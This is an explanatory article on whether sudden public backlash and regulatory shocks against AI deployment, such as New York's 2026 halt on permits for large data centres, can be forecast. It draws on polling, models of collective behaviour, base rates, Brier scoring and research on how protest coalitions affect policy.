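# Forecasting sudden public backlash and regulatory shocks against AI deployment

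## What is a regulatory shock, and what would count as forecasting one?

A regulatory shock is a binding restriction that takes effect within weeks or months and that most affected parties had not planned for. One example came on 14 July 2026, when New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed an order that stopped state environmental permits for new data centres (the buildings that house the computers AI systems run on) that need 50 megawatts of power or more. No state had imposed such a halt before, as Sataua reported in *‘New York will lead the way’* (2026). Less than seven weeks earlier, Hochul had told reporters that siting was "a local decision for municipalities", according to French (2026) in *New York’s governor doesn’t support statewide data center moratorium*.

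Governments have turned against technologies this quickly before, often after years of backing them. Nuclear power and genetically modified crops in Europe are the best-known cases. A forecaster would like to know whether the opposition that builds up beforehand provides enough information to predict such a decision. Suppose someone had asked in July 2025 whether any US state would halt permits for large data centres statewide by 31 July 2026. No state had ever done it, so a low probability was the sensible starting point. It is harder to say which facts about the opposition, visible at the time, would have justified raising that probability, and by how much.

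### Backlash, reversal and shock

A backlash is a rapid rise in opposition, through organising or voting, to a technology that is in use or being rolled out. A reversal is a decision by a government or company to withdraw support or permission it gave earlier. Backlashes often end without a reversal, and a reversal is not necessarily a shock.

Arizona is a fairly clean example of a reversal. According to Tech Policy Press' *The State of Data Center Policy in the United States*, it was one of several states that competed for data centres with generous tax exemptions. In June 2026 its governor signed a budget with a three-year moratorium (a temporary official halt) on new exemptions, as Sataua noted. It is doubtful that this was also a shock, because the state withdrew a subsidy but left building legal. New York's order was plainly a shock, but it fits less well as a reversal, because Hochul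 had said in the same May remarks that she was looking at the issue "intensely". Some restrictions fit neither term well, because there was no permission to reverse and hardly anyone to surprise. Miklian (2026), in *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, found councils that restricted data centres in counties where nobody had proposed one.

### Dislike, organised opposition and binding decisions

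Public dislike, organised opposition and binding decisions are separate things, and each can move without the others.

Dislike of AI is widespread in the United States. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys that recruited respondents at random and found more negative than positive views in all of them, although the size of the gap depended on the wording. In a June survey, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 9% were more excited, and 37% felt both equally (Pew Research Center, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). In late September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their own lives, 34% expected more good, and 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*,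 2026). Also in September, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Support for more regulation reached 66% in October, up six points since December 2025 (Navigator Research, *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

A forecaster cannot tell from these figures when a shock will come. In Pew Research Center's annual surveys from 2021 to 2026, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI was 37%, 38%, 52%, 51%, 50% and 52%. The latest survey has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the last four readings are barely distinguishable. Local restrictions on data centres, however, rose sharply. Miklian counts 603 between January 2017 and October 2026, 534 of them in 2026 alone. A forecaster who took the 52% in 2023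 as a sign of imminent restriction would have raised false alarms in 2024 and 2025 and been right in 2026, when the share was again 52%. The Pew question also concerns AI in daily life, whereas residents who fight a data centre mostly complain about power bills, water and noise.

Measures of how highly people prioritize AI change more. Navigator Research asked people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share choosing AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, still far behind inflation at 61%. Most of the rise came after New York's order, so a forecaster working in June could have made little use of it as a timing signal.

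After the November 2026 midterm elections, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Yet the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests over data centres. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports from exit polls that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. The 1% and the "over half" are probably compatible, because naming the thing that drove a vote is a much stricter test than agreeing that something mattered. Forecasting is harder because an issue that decides almost nobody's vote for Congress can still win or lose heavily when it is put directly on a ballot.

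Some organisation usually comes between public dislike of AI and a regulatory decision. The essay *Artificial Debates* argues that many people are already hostile to AI and lack only a political vehicle, which some opportunistic party or movement will eventually supply. This is an essayist's prediction, and there is little evidence yet on how quickly it might come true. Organised opposition does not guarantee a decision. Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash* counted nearly 100 data centre projects that met some opposition in one year and at least 25 cancellations, so most of the contested projects had not been cancelled by the end of that year. Conversely, Miklian found counties that adopted restrictions with no earlier protest on record, though the data would miss any protest that newspapers did not cover.

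### Three measures of an opposition

Breadth is the number of distinct kinds of groups, places and parties that oppose the technology. Forty residents' associations from one suburb are a large but narrow opposition. A farmers' union, a teachers' union, a church council and local branches of two rival parties would be a much broader one, even with fewer people.

Duration is how long the opposition has been continuously active before the decision. A group that marched in 2019 and then went quiet until 2025 therefore has a short duration in 2026. Duration is an ambiguous sign, because ten years of campaigning shows both that people care enough to keep going and that they have not won in that time.

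Composition means which groups make up the opposition and whether they matter to the person who decides. Broader opposition can have less influence. A coalition of twenty kinds of group may include nobody whose support a minister needs, while a single farm lobby that delivers the governing party's rural seats may be enough on its own. A national poll is a very poor measure of composition because it weights every adult equally, while a governor gives some groups more weight than others.

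All three have to describe the opposition as it stood on the day of the forecast. Groups like to join a winning side, so a coalition measured after the decision will look broader than the one a forecaster could have seen.

### Where, whether and when

Forecasting a reversal can mean three different tasks.

The first way to forecast a shock is to predict where one is likely. A forecaster could rank all 3,222 American counties and county equivalents by their chance of restricting data centres. By October 2026, 445 of them, about 14%, had done so. A good ranking would have put most of those near the top, even if the forecaster had no idea in which year they would act.

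Forecasting whether a reversal will happen by a given date requires a single probability and a rule for what counts as a reversal, and the rule is hard to write. New York's legislature passed a moratorium bill that started at 20 megawatts, while Hochul's order started at 50, according to Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026). Hochul issued the order instead of signing the bill, so "Will New York enact a moratorium law by 31 July?" resolves no, and "Will New York halt permits for large data centres?" resolves yes. A question about the length of the halt would be even harder to resolve. Hochul spoke of roughly a year, but the order has no fixed deadline and runs until a state agency finishes an environmental study, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). Even simple counts differ between sources.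 Miklian reports that voters rejected data centres in all 42 of November's ballot measures, while Mills reports 40 of 41.

Predicting exactly when a shock will happen is the hardest task. If a state has a 2% chance of a reversal every month, the chance of at least one within a year is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. That figure is useful to anyone planning to build there, but the risk is the same every month. To predict the month, a forecaster needs something that raises the risk at a particular time, such as an accident, a scandal or a scheduled vote.

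### Base rates and false alarms

The base rate is how often an outcome occurs among all comparable cases, including those where nothing happened. Because reversals are rare, a warning sign can appear before most of them and still be a false alarm most of the time. Suppose 5 of 100 campaigns against a technology end in reversal, and a sign such as a coalition above a certain breadth appears in 4 of those 5 and in 19 of the other 95. Only 4 of the 23 campaigns with the sign, about 17%, then end in reversal.

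| | Reversal | No reversal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign present | 4 | 19 | 23 |
| Sign absent | 1 | 76 | 77 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The sign appears before 80% of reversals and is absent in 80% of the campaigns that fail. Even so, only 4 of its 23 warnings (17%) are followed by a reversal, and the other 19 are false alarms. Somebody who always predicted "no reversal" would be correct in 95 cases out of 100, compared with 80 for somebody who trusted the sign.

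The sign is still useful because it raises the probability of a reversal from 5% to 17%, and its absence lowers that probability to about 1%. A developer who could insure against a reversal for a tenth of its cost should decline at 5% and buy at 17%. The share of warnings that are right also depends heavily on how common reversals are. If 30 of the 100 campaigns ended in reversal, an equally accurate sign would give 38 warnings, and 24 of them (63%) would be right.

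The base rate for AI is not stable. Miklian's count includes 534 restrictions in 2026 but only 69 in the nine years before, fewer than eight a year. A forecaster who assumed that rate would continue would have underestimated 2026 by a factor of about seventy. Better record-keeping may explain some of the jump, but surely not most of it. The base rate also depends on which counties are included. The 445 counties with restrictions are 14% of all counties, but only 703 counties had a data centre project on record, and the rate among those alone would be different.

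### Why famous reversals mislead

Now suppose a researcher studies only the 5 campaigns that ended in reversal. Four of them had a broad coalition, so the researcher concludes that broad coalitions cause reversals. But the study leaves out the 19 campaigns that had equally broad coalitions and did not end in reversal. Choosing cases by how they ended is called selection on the outcome, and it makes almost any common feature of protest look like a cause.

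Protest research has this problem to a considerable degree. In *Putting Social Movements in their Place*, the sociologists McAdam and Boudet (2012) argue that their field tends to pick successful struggles, and so exaggerates how common movements are and how much they matter. They say its main tool has been the single case study. They started instead from communities where somebody proposed an environmentally risky energy project, whether or not anyone objected. Only one of the 20 communities produced a movement. *Movement Emergence and Success* counts 28 protests in all, 24 in that one community, with no arrests, injuries or property damage.

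The sample is small, and the projects date from 2000 to 2005, before social media made it easy for one town to copy another, so the figure of one in twenty shouldn't be applied to data centres. Forecasters can still use the same method, which is to list the places where a reversal could have happened and count the reversals.

### Scoring a forecast

A single outcome cannot show whether a probability was right, since events with a 20% chance do happen. The usual measure of accuracy over many forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

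Suppose a forecaster, or a prediction market where people trade on the outcome, gives an event a probability of 0.55 and it happens. The score is (0.55 − 1)² = 0.2025. If the forecast is 0.91 and the event does not happen, the score is (0.91 − 0)² = 0.8281. Lower scores are better, and squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Always forecasting 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens, so the first forecast did slightly better than that and the second did far worse.

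When events are rare, a low score is easy to get, so it is weak evidence of skill. In the 100 campaigns, a forecaster who always says 5% averages 0.0475 without knowing anything about any of them. A forecaster who uses the sign properly, saying 17% when it appears and 1% when it does not, averages about 0.043, so a sign that catches four reversals in five improves the score by only about a tenth. A forecaster who treats the sign as proof of a reversal and its absence as proof of safety is completely wrong 20 times and averages 0.20, roughly four times worse than always saying 5%.

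## Why do political reversals often come suddenly?

In less than seven weeks, New York went from letting its municipalities decide on data centres to halting permits statewide, although the share of Americans who worry about AI had hardly changed since 2023. Social scientists have proposed several ways in which slowly changing opinion can produce a sudden decision. They disagree about how much of the risk an outsider could see beforehand, which is what a forecaster needs to know.

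### Nearly identical crowds

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) offers one explanation, using a thought experiment about riots. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person will, and it is lower for people with less to lose from an arrest. Suppose a crowd of 100 people has one person with a threshold of 0, one with 1, one with 2 and so on up to 99. The person at 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person at 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person at 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person at 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would join the first rioter. The average threshold differs by only 0.01 between the two crowds, so an ordinary poll could not detect the difference.

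Less contrived crowds can behave the same way. Write r(t) for the share of the crowd that has joined by time t, and F(x) for the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter modeled 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with a mean of 25, and varied only the standard deviation. As it rises to about 12.2, the final number of rioters gradually increases to about six. Just past 12.2, the number jumps to nearly 100, because F(r) = r no longer has a solution at a low value of r where the riot would stop.

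Granovetter meant the model to cover strikes and voting too, and it carries over easily to legislators who will back a moratorium once enough colleagues have. Even a forecaster who knew every threshold in a city could not predict what a particular crowd would do. If crowds of 100 form at random in a large city with the same even spread of thresholds, 37% of them contain nobody with a threshold of 0, and another 14% contain one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1, so over half of the gatherings end with one rioter or none. But if each gathering has a 10% chance of becoming a large riot, the chance of avoiding one over ten gatherings is only 35%, so it helps to count the occasions on which people could act.

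The argument is mathematical, and thresholds are very hard to observe before people act. Granovetter also found that the large riot was less stable than the small one. When friends influenced one another more than strangers did, the crowd that had produced 100 rioters most often produced one, while the crowd that had produced one rarely produced more than ten. This fits the low base rate of reversals, since most opposition that could snowball presumably does not.

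### Opinions that people hide

The economist Timur Kuran offered a reason why people wait for others. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, separated a person's private preference, the position he or she would take in a secret ballot, from the preference that person states in public. Put the government's programme at 0 and the opposition's at 1, and let x be somebody's private position between them. Let S be the share of the public, weighted by influence, that this person expects to side openly with the opposition. He or she joins the opposition when

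F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x).

F and f are the social rewards of belonging to the opposition and to the government's side, and each grows with the size of its side. N is the comfort of speaking honestly, which grows as a person's public position gets closer to their private one. When S rises, the rewards of joining the opposition grow and those of staying loyal shrink, so people with milder private objections switch sides, which raises S for everyone else. A government can therefore lose its public support quickly even if nobody's private views have changed.

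Kuran points to well-informed people who failed to see revolutions coming. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy ended, a CIA study judged the Shah's position very secure. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the opposition from exile, told close associates that the Shah would survive. These cases are good evidence that being well informed and strongly motivated does not guarantee foresight, but poor evidence of how often large changes come as a surprise, because Kuran chose three revolutions that had surprised people and set gradual changes of regime aside. Kuran also warned that a revolution brings out so many hidden grievances that almost any writer can then explain why it had to happen. In *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, Kuran (1995) argued that the surprises will continue because people will go on concealing what they want.

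This explanation may have limited application to AI in a democracy, since Americans tell pollsters quite freely that AI worries them. Concealment is more plausible among legislators, officials and employees whose careers depend on people who favour the industry. Secret ballots can also reveal private preferences. When local voters rejected data centres in nearly every contest in November 2026, politicians may well have learned something they could not have learned from public meetings, which attract the most committed people.

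### Turnout as information

Protest can have the same effect where there is no free vote. In Leipzig, in East Germany, around 1,200 people gathered at St Nicholas Church on Monday 4 September 1989, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* (the SED was the ruling communist party). The Monday marches grew to up to 20,000 people on 2 October, at least 70,000 on 9 October and 120,000 on 16 October, according to two pages by the city's Museum in der Runden Ecke, *October 2, 1989* and *October 9, 1989*. The authorities had 8,000 security personnel waiting on 9 October but withdrew them. Erich Honecker, the party leader, lost office two days after the 16 October march.

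In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), the political scientist Susanne Lohmann interprets 42 Monday demonstrations in East Germany, held in five cycles between 1989 and 1991, as an informational cascade, in which people learn from what others do. In her account, each East German knew only a little about how bad the regime was, and a large turnout showed that many others also thought it was bad. Once that was public, the regime was no longer viable. The marches then dwindled because people had little left to learn from them.

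In Lohmann's theory, the political effect of a protest depends on the gap between actual and expected turnout. Moderates count for more than extremists, who would have marched anyway. A governor may therefore learn nothing from a thousand regular activists outside a statehouse, but a good deal from two hundred farmers who have never protested before. A forecaster would need to record expected as well as actual turnout. Whether broad coalitions win more often is an empirical question.

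Lohmann's explanation is not the only one that fits the Leipzig numbers. Marching also becomes safer as crowds grow, so Granovetter's and Kuran's models would produce a similar rise in turnout. The decline fits Lohmann's account better, but people also stop marching because they have won.

### Long stability and sudden bursts

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explain sudden reversals by how governments work rather than how crowds behave. In their theory of punctuated equilibrium, policy stays nearly the same for long periods and then changes a great deal at once. Governments can attend to only a few matters at a time, so they leave the rest to small circles of specialists, agencies and firms that make minor adjustments. Rules that require many people to agree make change harder still. If pressure to change a rule grew by one unit a month, but a ministry acted only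 when it reached twenty, outsiders would see nineteen months without any change and then one large change, even though the pressure had risen steadily.

Budgets can be used to test this theory because they show how much each spending category changes every year. If spending followed need closely, and need changed for many unrelated reasons, the yearly percentage changes would roughly form a bell curve. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) compared European and North American governments and instead found a great many tiny changes, few moderate ones and far more drastic ones than a bell curve would produce. The size of this effect varied with countries' formal institutions. Researchers usually measure it by kurtosis, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean in standard deviations, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme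 values are common. Kurtosis tends to be higher where institutions make decisions harder, as the theory implies.

Under a bell curve, a change of more than four standard deviations happens about once in 16,000 cases. The double-exponential curve fits American data on elections and several stages of policymaking better, and under it such a change happens about once in 290 cases. Extreme changes seem to be even more common in budgets, though how common is uncertain. Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020), in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, caution that the plots researchers often use to identify such patterns can mislead.

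Budget data are also an imperfect guide to bans. A prohibition may cost the treasury almost nothing, and a war can cause a huge jump in spending without any resistance having built up first. The main lesson for AI is that a forecaster should keep some probability on a drastic change even where policy has barely changed for a decade, but the distribution of past changes doesn't help predict the year in which one will happen.

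### Trigger events

Something still has to push an issue up a crowded agenda, and disasters can do this. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland examined earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as focusing events, which are sudden, fairly rare and harmful. The Exxon Valdez tanker spill in Alaska ended fourteen years of deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had less concrete results, which Birkland attributes to its less tangible damage and to a debate that was already polarised.

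A stalled proposal is probably among the more useful signs to look for, because a government under pressure to act within weeks has little time to draft a new one. The date of the Exxon Valdez spill was unpredictable, but it was public knowledge that Congress already had a contested proposal before it. In New York, a moratorium bill already existed when Governor Hochul acted. An event alone does not explain a reversal, since the 2011 Fukushima accident reversed nuclear policy in some countries but not in others.

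### When business loses its quiet

Publicity also changes who has influence over a decision. *Quiet politics and business power* (Culpepper, 2011) studies the rules on hostile takeovers in Europe and Japan. Takeovers can lead to layoffs and reorganisation, yet the public rarely follows the rules on them. Parties and legislatures mostly stay away, and managers get the rules they want through skilled lobbying and the deference of legislators. Culpepper concludes that business power falls as public attention to an issue rises.

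If Culpepper is right, an industry's past success with regulators is a poor guide to how it will fare once its issue gets wide public attention. Years of favourable treatment could mean that AI companies have strong political support, or only that few voters were watching. Takeover rules mostly illustrate what happens when few voters are watching. A study by Mark Smith, which an essay in *American Affairs* summarises, offers better evidence about issues that the public follows. Smith examined more than 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position, and found that the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side.

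Business can still win political fights in public. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) describes a Swiss vote on an inheritance tax in which united business associations argued that the tax would kill small and medium-sized firms, and helped turn opinion against it. Swiss business was also united in popular votes on immigration and executive pay, but lost them. In Britain after the financial crisis, the large banks stopped acting together once it was clear the government would impose harsh reforms, and each worried about its own structure. A forecaster should therefore ask whether the industry is divided, as well as who opposes it.

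Public attention seems an unusually promising warning sign because surveys and news coverage measure it continuously, but it can also rise in response to a decision, as it may have done for AI after New York's order.

### Why concern fades

In a 1972 article on environmental concern, the economist Anthony Downs described an issue-attention cycle that gives a reason to expect most alarms to pass. A problem exists for some time before the public notices it. The public then becomes alarmed and enthusiastic about solving it, gradually realizes what a solution would cost, and slowly loses interest. In the final stage, the issue gets only occasional attention.

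Downs and the punctuated-equilibrium theorists imply opposite forecasts for opposition that has lasted two years without a result. Punctuated-equilibrium theory holds that pressure accumulates behind institutional resistance, so the risk of a reversal should rise with time. Downs argued that attention drains away, in which case the risk should be highest soon after a trigger event and then fall. The steady share of Americans worried about AI does not settle which is right, because Downs was writing about attention, and people can stay worried about something they have stopped thinking about.

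In *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested the cycle by coding 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the American federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, which came during or just after the peak of public concern. In areas where they could compare the periods, organisational activity averaged 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. They infer that interest declines but does not return to its earlier level.

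The 66% figure is somewhat unreliable because government may have become more active overall during the period, and Peters and Hogwood's final "decade" lasts twelve and a half years. In transport, one of the areas they cite, their counts imply fewer events per year after the 1960s peak than before it. The inference is still plausible, because agencies have budgets, and their staff and clients resist abolition. Peters and Hogwood also point out that Downs left it unclear whether people notice the costs before or after the government acts. If they notice afterwards, a restriction adopted during the alarm can easily outlast it.

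### Vulnerability without a date

The risk of a reversal depends on how often trigger events occur and how likely each one is to lead to a reversal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a serious trigger event reaches each of two states about once every two years. It leads to a reversal 30% of the time in the vulnerable state, where a bill is already waiting and the industry is divided, and 2% of the time in the other. The chance of a reversal within a year is then 1 − e^(−0.5 × 0.3), or about 14%, in the vulnerable state and about 1% in the other. A forecaster who could tell the two states apart would be very useful to a developer, even though the risk in any single month is only slightly above 1% in the vulnerable one.

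Granovetter and Kuran give reasons to doubt that forecasters can see even how vulnerable a situation is to reversal, since tiny differences between crowds can change the outcome and people hide their views. Their arguments carry less weight where polls are anonymous, ballots are secret and bills are public. Forecasters can also sometimes anticipate timing, because they can know months ahead when a legislature will adjourn or a town will vote.

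Three observations would count against this view. If reversals were about as common in places with no waiting bill and no organised opposition as in places with both, vulnerability would not be visible in advance. The counties that restricted data centres without any recorded protest may be an early sign of this. Timing would be more predictable than these theories allow if forecasters could regularly name the month of an unscheduled reversal, with better Brier scores than someone who spread the same yearly probability evenly over twelve months. And if most reversals followed a long series of small, public restrictions, they would seem sudden partly because people remember the abrupt cases and forget the gradual ones.

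## Do broader, longer or more varied coalitions win more often?

Comparing campaigns that won with campaigns that lost can make broad coalitions look more effective than they are. A very unpopular technology attracts many kinds of opponents and also gives politicians a reason to restrict it, so broad coalitions would win more often even if their breadth had no effect. Forecasters can still use this correlation without knowing its cause, but it may not hold in a new setting such as AI if something other than breadth produces it. Experiments give more reliable evidence of cause because they change one feature of a protest and hold the others fixed.

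### What politicians and voters notice

The best evidence on politicians comes from Belgium, where Wouters and Walgrave surveyed 269 members of parliament, ministers and party leaders in the spring of 2015 for *Demonstrating Power* (2017). They reached 65% of the politicians they contacted. Each politician watched two invented television reports about a march for better treatment of asylum seekers. The 32 versions of the report varied whether the crowd was about 500 people or more than 5,000, made one demand or several, stayed peaceful or broke shop windows, and had another march planned. They also varied whether the crowd was mainly undocumented migrants or also included Belgians and a wide variety of associations. After each report, the politicians rated from 0 to 10 how much the issue mattered to them, how far they agreed with the marchers and whether they would act.

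The experiment assigned versions at random, so differences in the ratings show cause and effect. The larger crowd raised all three ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points, and a single demand raised them by about as much. Peaceful behaviour increased agreement by 0.4 but barely changed the other two ratings. A planned follow-up march, the closest test of duration, raised the importance rating by 0.18, which was only marginally significant. The mix of participants, the closest test of breadth, had no significant effect, and Wouters and Walgrave left the estimate out of their article. The other estimates had standard errors of about 0.1, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 0.2.

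These effects are all small compared with the effect of politicians' existing views. A march with every advantage scored 6.4 for agreement and one with none scored 5.3, while the most sympathetic type of politician scored 8.6 and the least sympathetic 2.4. Wouters and Walgrave suspect that protest has more room to change minds on issues newer than asylum, and AI may be such an issue. The crowd-size effect could come from size or from the surprise that Lohmann's theory emphasises, because the report on the large march described turnout as higher than expected and the report on the small one described it as lower.

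Ordinary citizens did respond to diversity among protesters. In *The Persuasive Power of Protest*, Wouters (2019) ran similar experiments, using an asylum march in Belgium and a Black Lives Matter march against police brutality in the United States. In both countries, people supported the marchers more when the participants were diverse, well behaved and united. Broader coalitions might therefore influence politicians indirectly, by first winning over voters, though neither experiment tested whether politicians then respond.

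*Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians' Engagement with Protests* describes a further experiment, with 1,003 local politicians. Peaceful protests drew the most responsive reactions, while large ones mostly influenced what a party put on its agenda. The pattern was different among left-wing politicians, who saw the protesters as their own voters, as one would expect if composition matters. But politicians were not randomly assigned to be left-wing, so this comparison is only correlational. All three studies record what people say minutes after seeing a protest, which may be a poor guide to how a minister acts months later.

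### Campaigns to remove a government

Most of the evidence that broad movements win comes from campaigns against governments. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan built a database of 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), the database included only campaigns that involved at least 1,000 people and sought to overthrow a regime rather than reform it, and it counted a campaign as successful only if it reached its goal within a year of its peak. More than half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the armed ones. Chenoweth and Stephan think this is partly because a wider range of people can join an unarmed campaign.

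The 3.5% rule comes from the same data. It holds that no government has withstood a campaign in which 3.5% of the population (nearly 12 million people in the United States) took part in a single peak event. Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, has since called the figure a description of past movements, and reports that Bahrain's movement of 2011–2014 failed even though over 6% of the population took part at its peak. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5%. As a warning sign, the threshold therefore gives few false alarms but misses most successes. The movements in the data also came before the rule, and Chenoweth warns, in remarks collected by the Commons Library, that nobody knows whether it will hold for organisers who deliberately aim for 3.5%.

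The success rate of civil resistance has also fallen, from 65% in the 1990s to below 34% since 2010, according to Harvard Magazine. Chenoweth suggests several reasons, one of which is that digital tools have made it easier to gather thousands of people, so a demonstration no longer conveys the same urgency. If so, a forecaster who treats an AI protest as equivalent to a 1985 protest of the same size will overrate the AI protest.

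The database probably omits some failed nonviolent campaigns, because they attract little attention. Dworschak (2023) reran the original analysis in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*. In the model with the most controls, the advantage of nonviolence was 0.43 with a standard error of 0.68, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In simulations, adding a single failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn the main finding. An earlier critic listed 13 South American campaigns missing from the database. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those succeeded.

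Chenoweth and Stephan's comparison of nonviolent and violent campaigns does not test breadth. *Joining forces* (Dahlum 2023) tests it directly by recording which social groups took part in each anti-regime campaign from 1900 to 2013, including peasants, industrial workers, public employees and the urban middle classes. Campaigns with more varied participants toppled regimes more often, and campaign size did not explain the difference. Dahlum gives the example of El Salvador, where mostly peasants took part in the 1932 campaign, while the 1944 campaign that overthrew the government also included workers, public employees and the middle classes.

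If the data leave out some failed campaigns, Dahlum's result is probably too weak, since small, failed campaigns by one social group are the easiest to overlook. Reverse causation is a more serious worry. People join when a regime looks likely to fall, as Kuran's theory implies, so a coalition may broaden because it is winning.

Which groups take part also matters. *Who Revolts?* (Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig, 2019), a study of opposition movements from 1900 to 2006, found that movements dominated by industrial workers or the urban middle classes led to democracy more often than others. The result for workers was very robust when the study allowed for other explanations, but the evidence for the middle classes was mixed.

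### Why the results transfer poorly to technology rules

Chenoweth warns that the findings may not apply to movements that want reform. A ruler who gives in to one of these campaigns loses power and perhaps liberty, while a governor who pauses permits for data centres loses some investment and some donors, and may gain votes. Because the governor has much less to lose by giving in, far fewer opponents may be enough, and 3.5% is almost certainly much too high a threshold for a moratorium.

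Breadth may also work differently in campaigns against a technology than in campaigns against an autocrat. A varied crowd helps against an autocrat partly because it includes people whom soldiers and officials know. Harvard Magazine reports that police in Belgrade ignored an order to fire on demonstrators in 2000 and later said they thought they had seen a friend or cousin in the crowd. But a state agency can stop issuing permits without anyone disobeying an order. The closest equivalent for a technology is probably a group that normally supports the governor turning against a project, which depends more on who is in the coalition than on how broad it is.

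Dahlum notes that varied movements can be "negative coalitions", whose members agree on removing a regime but not on what should replace it. This weakness may matter less in campaigns against technology, because opponents of a data centre don't need to agree on a replacement. Farmers who worry about water and families who worry about power bills can support the same halt.

### Protest and policy in democracies

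Studies of ordinary policy have found weaker effects. In *Useless Protest?*, Giugni (2007) compared the yearly number of American ecology, antinuclear and peace protests between 1975 and 1995 with federal policy in each field, measured by government spending. Giugni tested whether protest changes policy directly, by first winning over politicians or the public, or only when it coincides with both powerful allies and favourable opinion. Protest had little or no effect by itself, and any effect it had depended on the presence of both allies and favourable opinion.

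This is weak evidence that protest is useless. Yearly spending gives only about twenty observations for each movement, so Giugni could have missed a moderate effect. Spending is also a poor guide to bans. *Research shows protests get action on the environment* (University of Washington, 2004) describes sociologist Jon Agnone's analysis of 406 pro-environmental bills that Congress passed between 1960 and 1994. He concluded that protest did more than working inside the system. The two results may not conflict much, because Congress can pass a law without spending more. Agnone also found that bills had a much better chance under a Democratic majority in Congress, so who was deciding mattered there as well.

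Giugni's combination of conditions resembles political mediation, a theory that the sociologist Edwin Amenta and colleagues developed by studying the American old-age pension movement of the 1930s and 1940s. They argue that a movement's effect depends on its political setting. Modest organising may be enough where officials already sympathise, but in a hostile setting a movement may have to threaten politicians' seats.

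If Amenta is right, studies that average over all settings will understate the effect of protest in some of them. Suppose protesters have a powerful ally in one state in ten, and protest raises the chance of a restriction by 20 percentage points in those states but has no effect in the others. The average effect is then two points, which most studies would fail to detect. A forecaster who knew which states had an ally could predict restrictions much better than that average suggests.

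The strongest causal evidence from real protests concerns turnout. On 15 April 2009, between 440,000 and 810,000 Americans attended rallies of the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and federal spending. Politically sympathetic places would have had larger rallies, but they would also have voted more Republican without them, so *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used rain to isolate the effect of turnout. Rain keeps people at home, and whether it rains on a particular day is close to random after accounting for how often it rains in that place in April. The study compared places that were dry that day with places that had at least a tenth of an inch of rain.

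An increase of 0.1 percentage points in the share of the population that protested raised the Republican share of the vote in 2010 by 1.9 points. Sitting members of Congress also voted more conservatively after large protests in their districts. When the analysis was repeated with rain on other dates between 1980 and 2008, none produced a cumulative effect as large. Rain could also have affected the vote by making rallies shorter or gloomier, not just smaller, but that would still show that the rallies mattered.

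The result fits poorly with Lohmann's account of protest as information. Politicians can't learn what voters think from a sunny day, and the effect on incumbents did not fade as better information arrived. Madestam and colleagues think the rallies worked by bringing together people who then organised locally. The 2009 protesters were between 0.1% and 0.3% of the population, so a movement far smaller than 3.5% of the population changed votes in Congress. It was also politically narrow, though it held rallies in 542 counties. But the study measures only the effect of more of the same people turning up, so it can't show whether a more varied crowd would have done better.

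The Tea Party may also be an exception. *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* examines 14 movements from 2017 to 2022, using surveys from before and after each one began and local differences in protest intensity. Protests prompted a lot of online activity but, apart from the Black Lives Matter protests after the murder of George Floyd, hardly any change in political attitudes or votes. Attention was also the main outcome in Walgrave and Vliegenthart's *The Complex Agenda-Setting Power of Protest*, which followed 25 issues in Belgium from 1993 to 2000. The number and size of demonstrations affected how much attention parliament and government gave an issue, but attention is still some way short of a binding decision.

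### Counting the places where nobody protested

Nearly all of this research starts from protests that happened. McAdam and Boudet started from proposed projects instead, but they found only one movement in 20 communities, so they could not compare broad and narrow coalitions.

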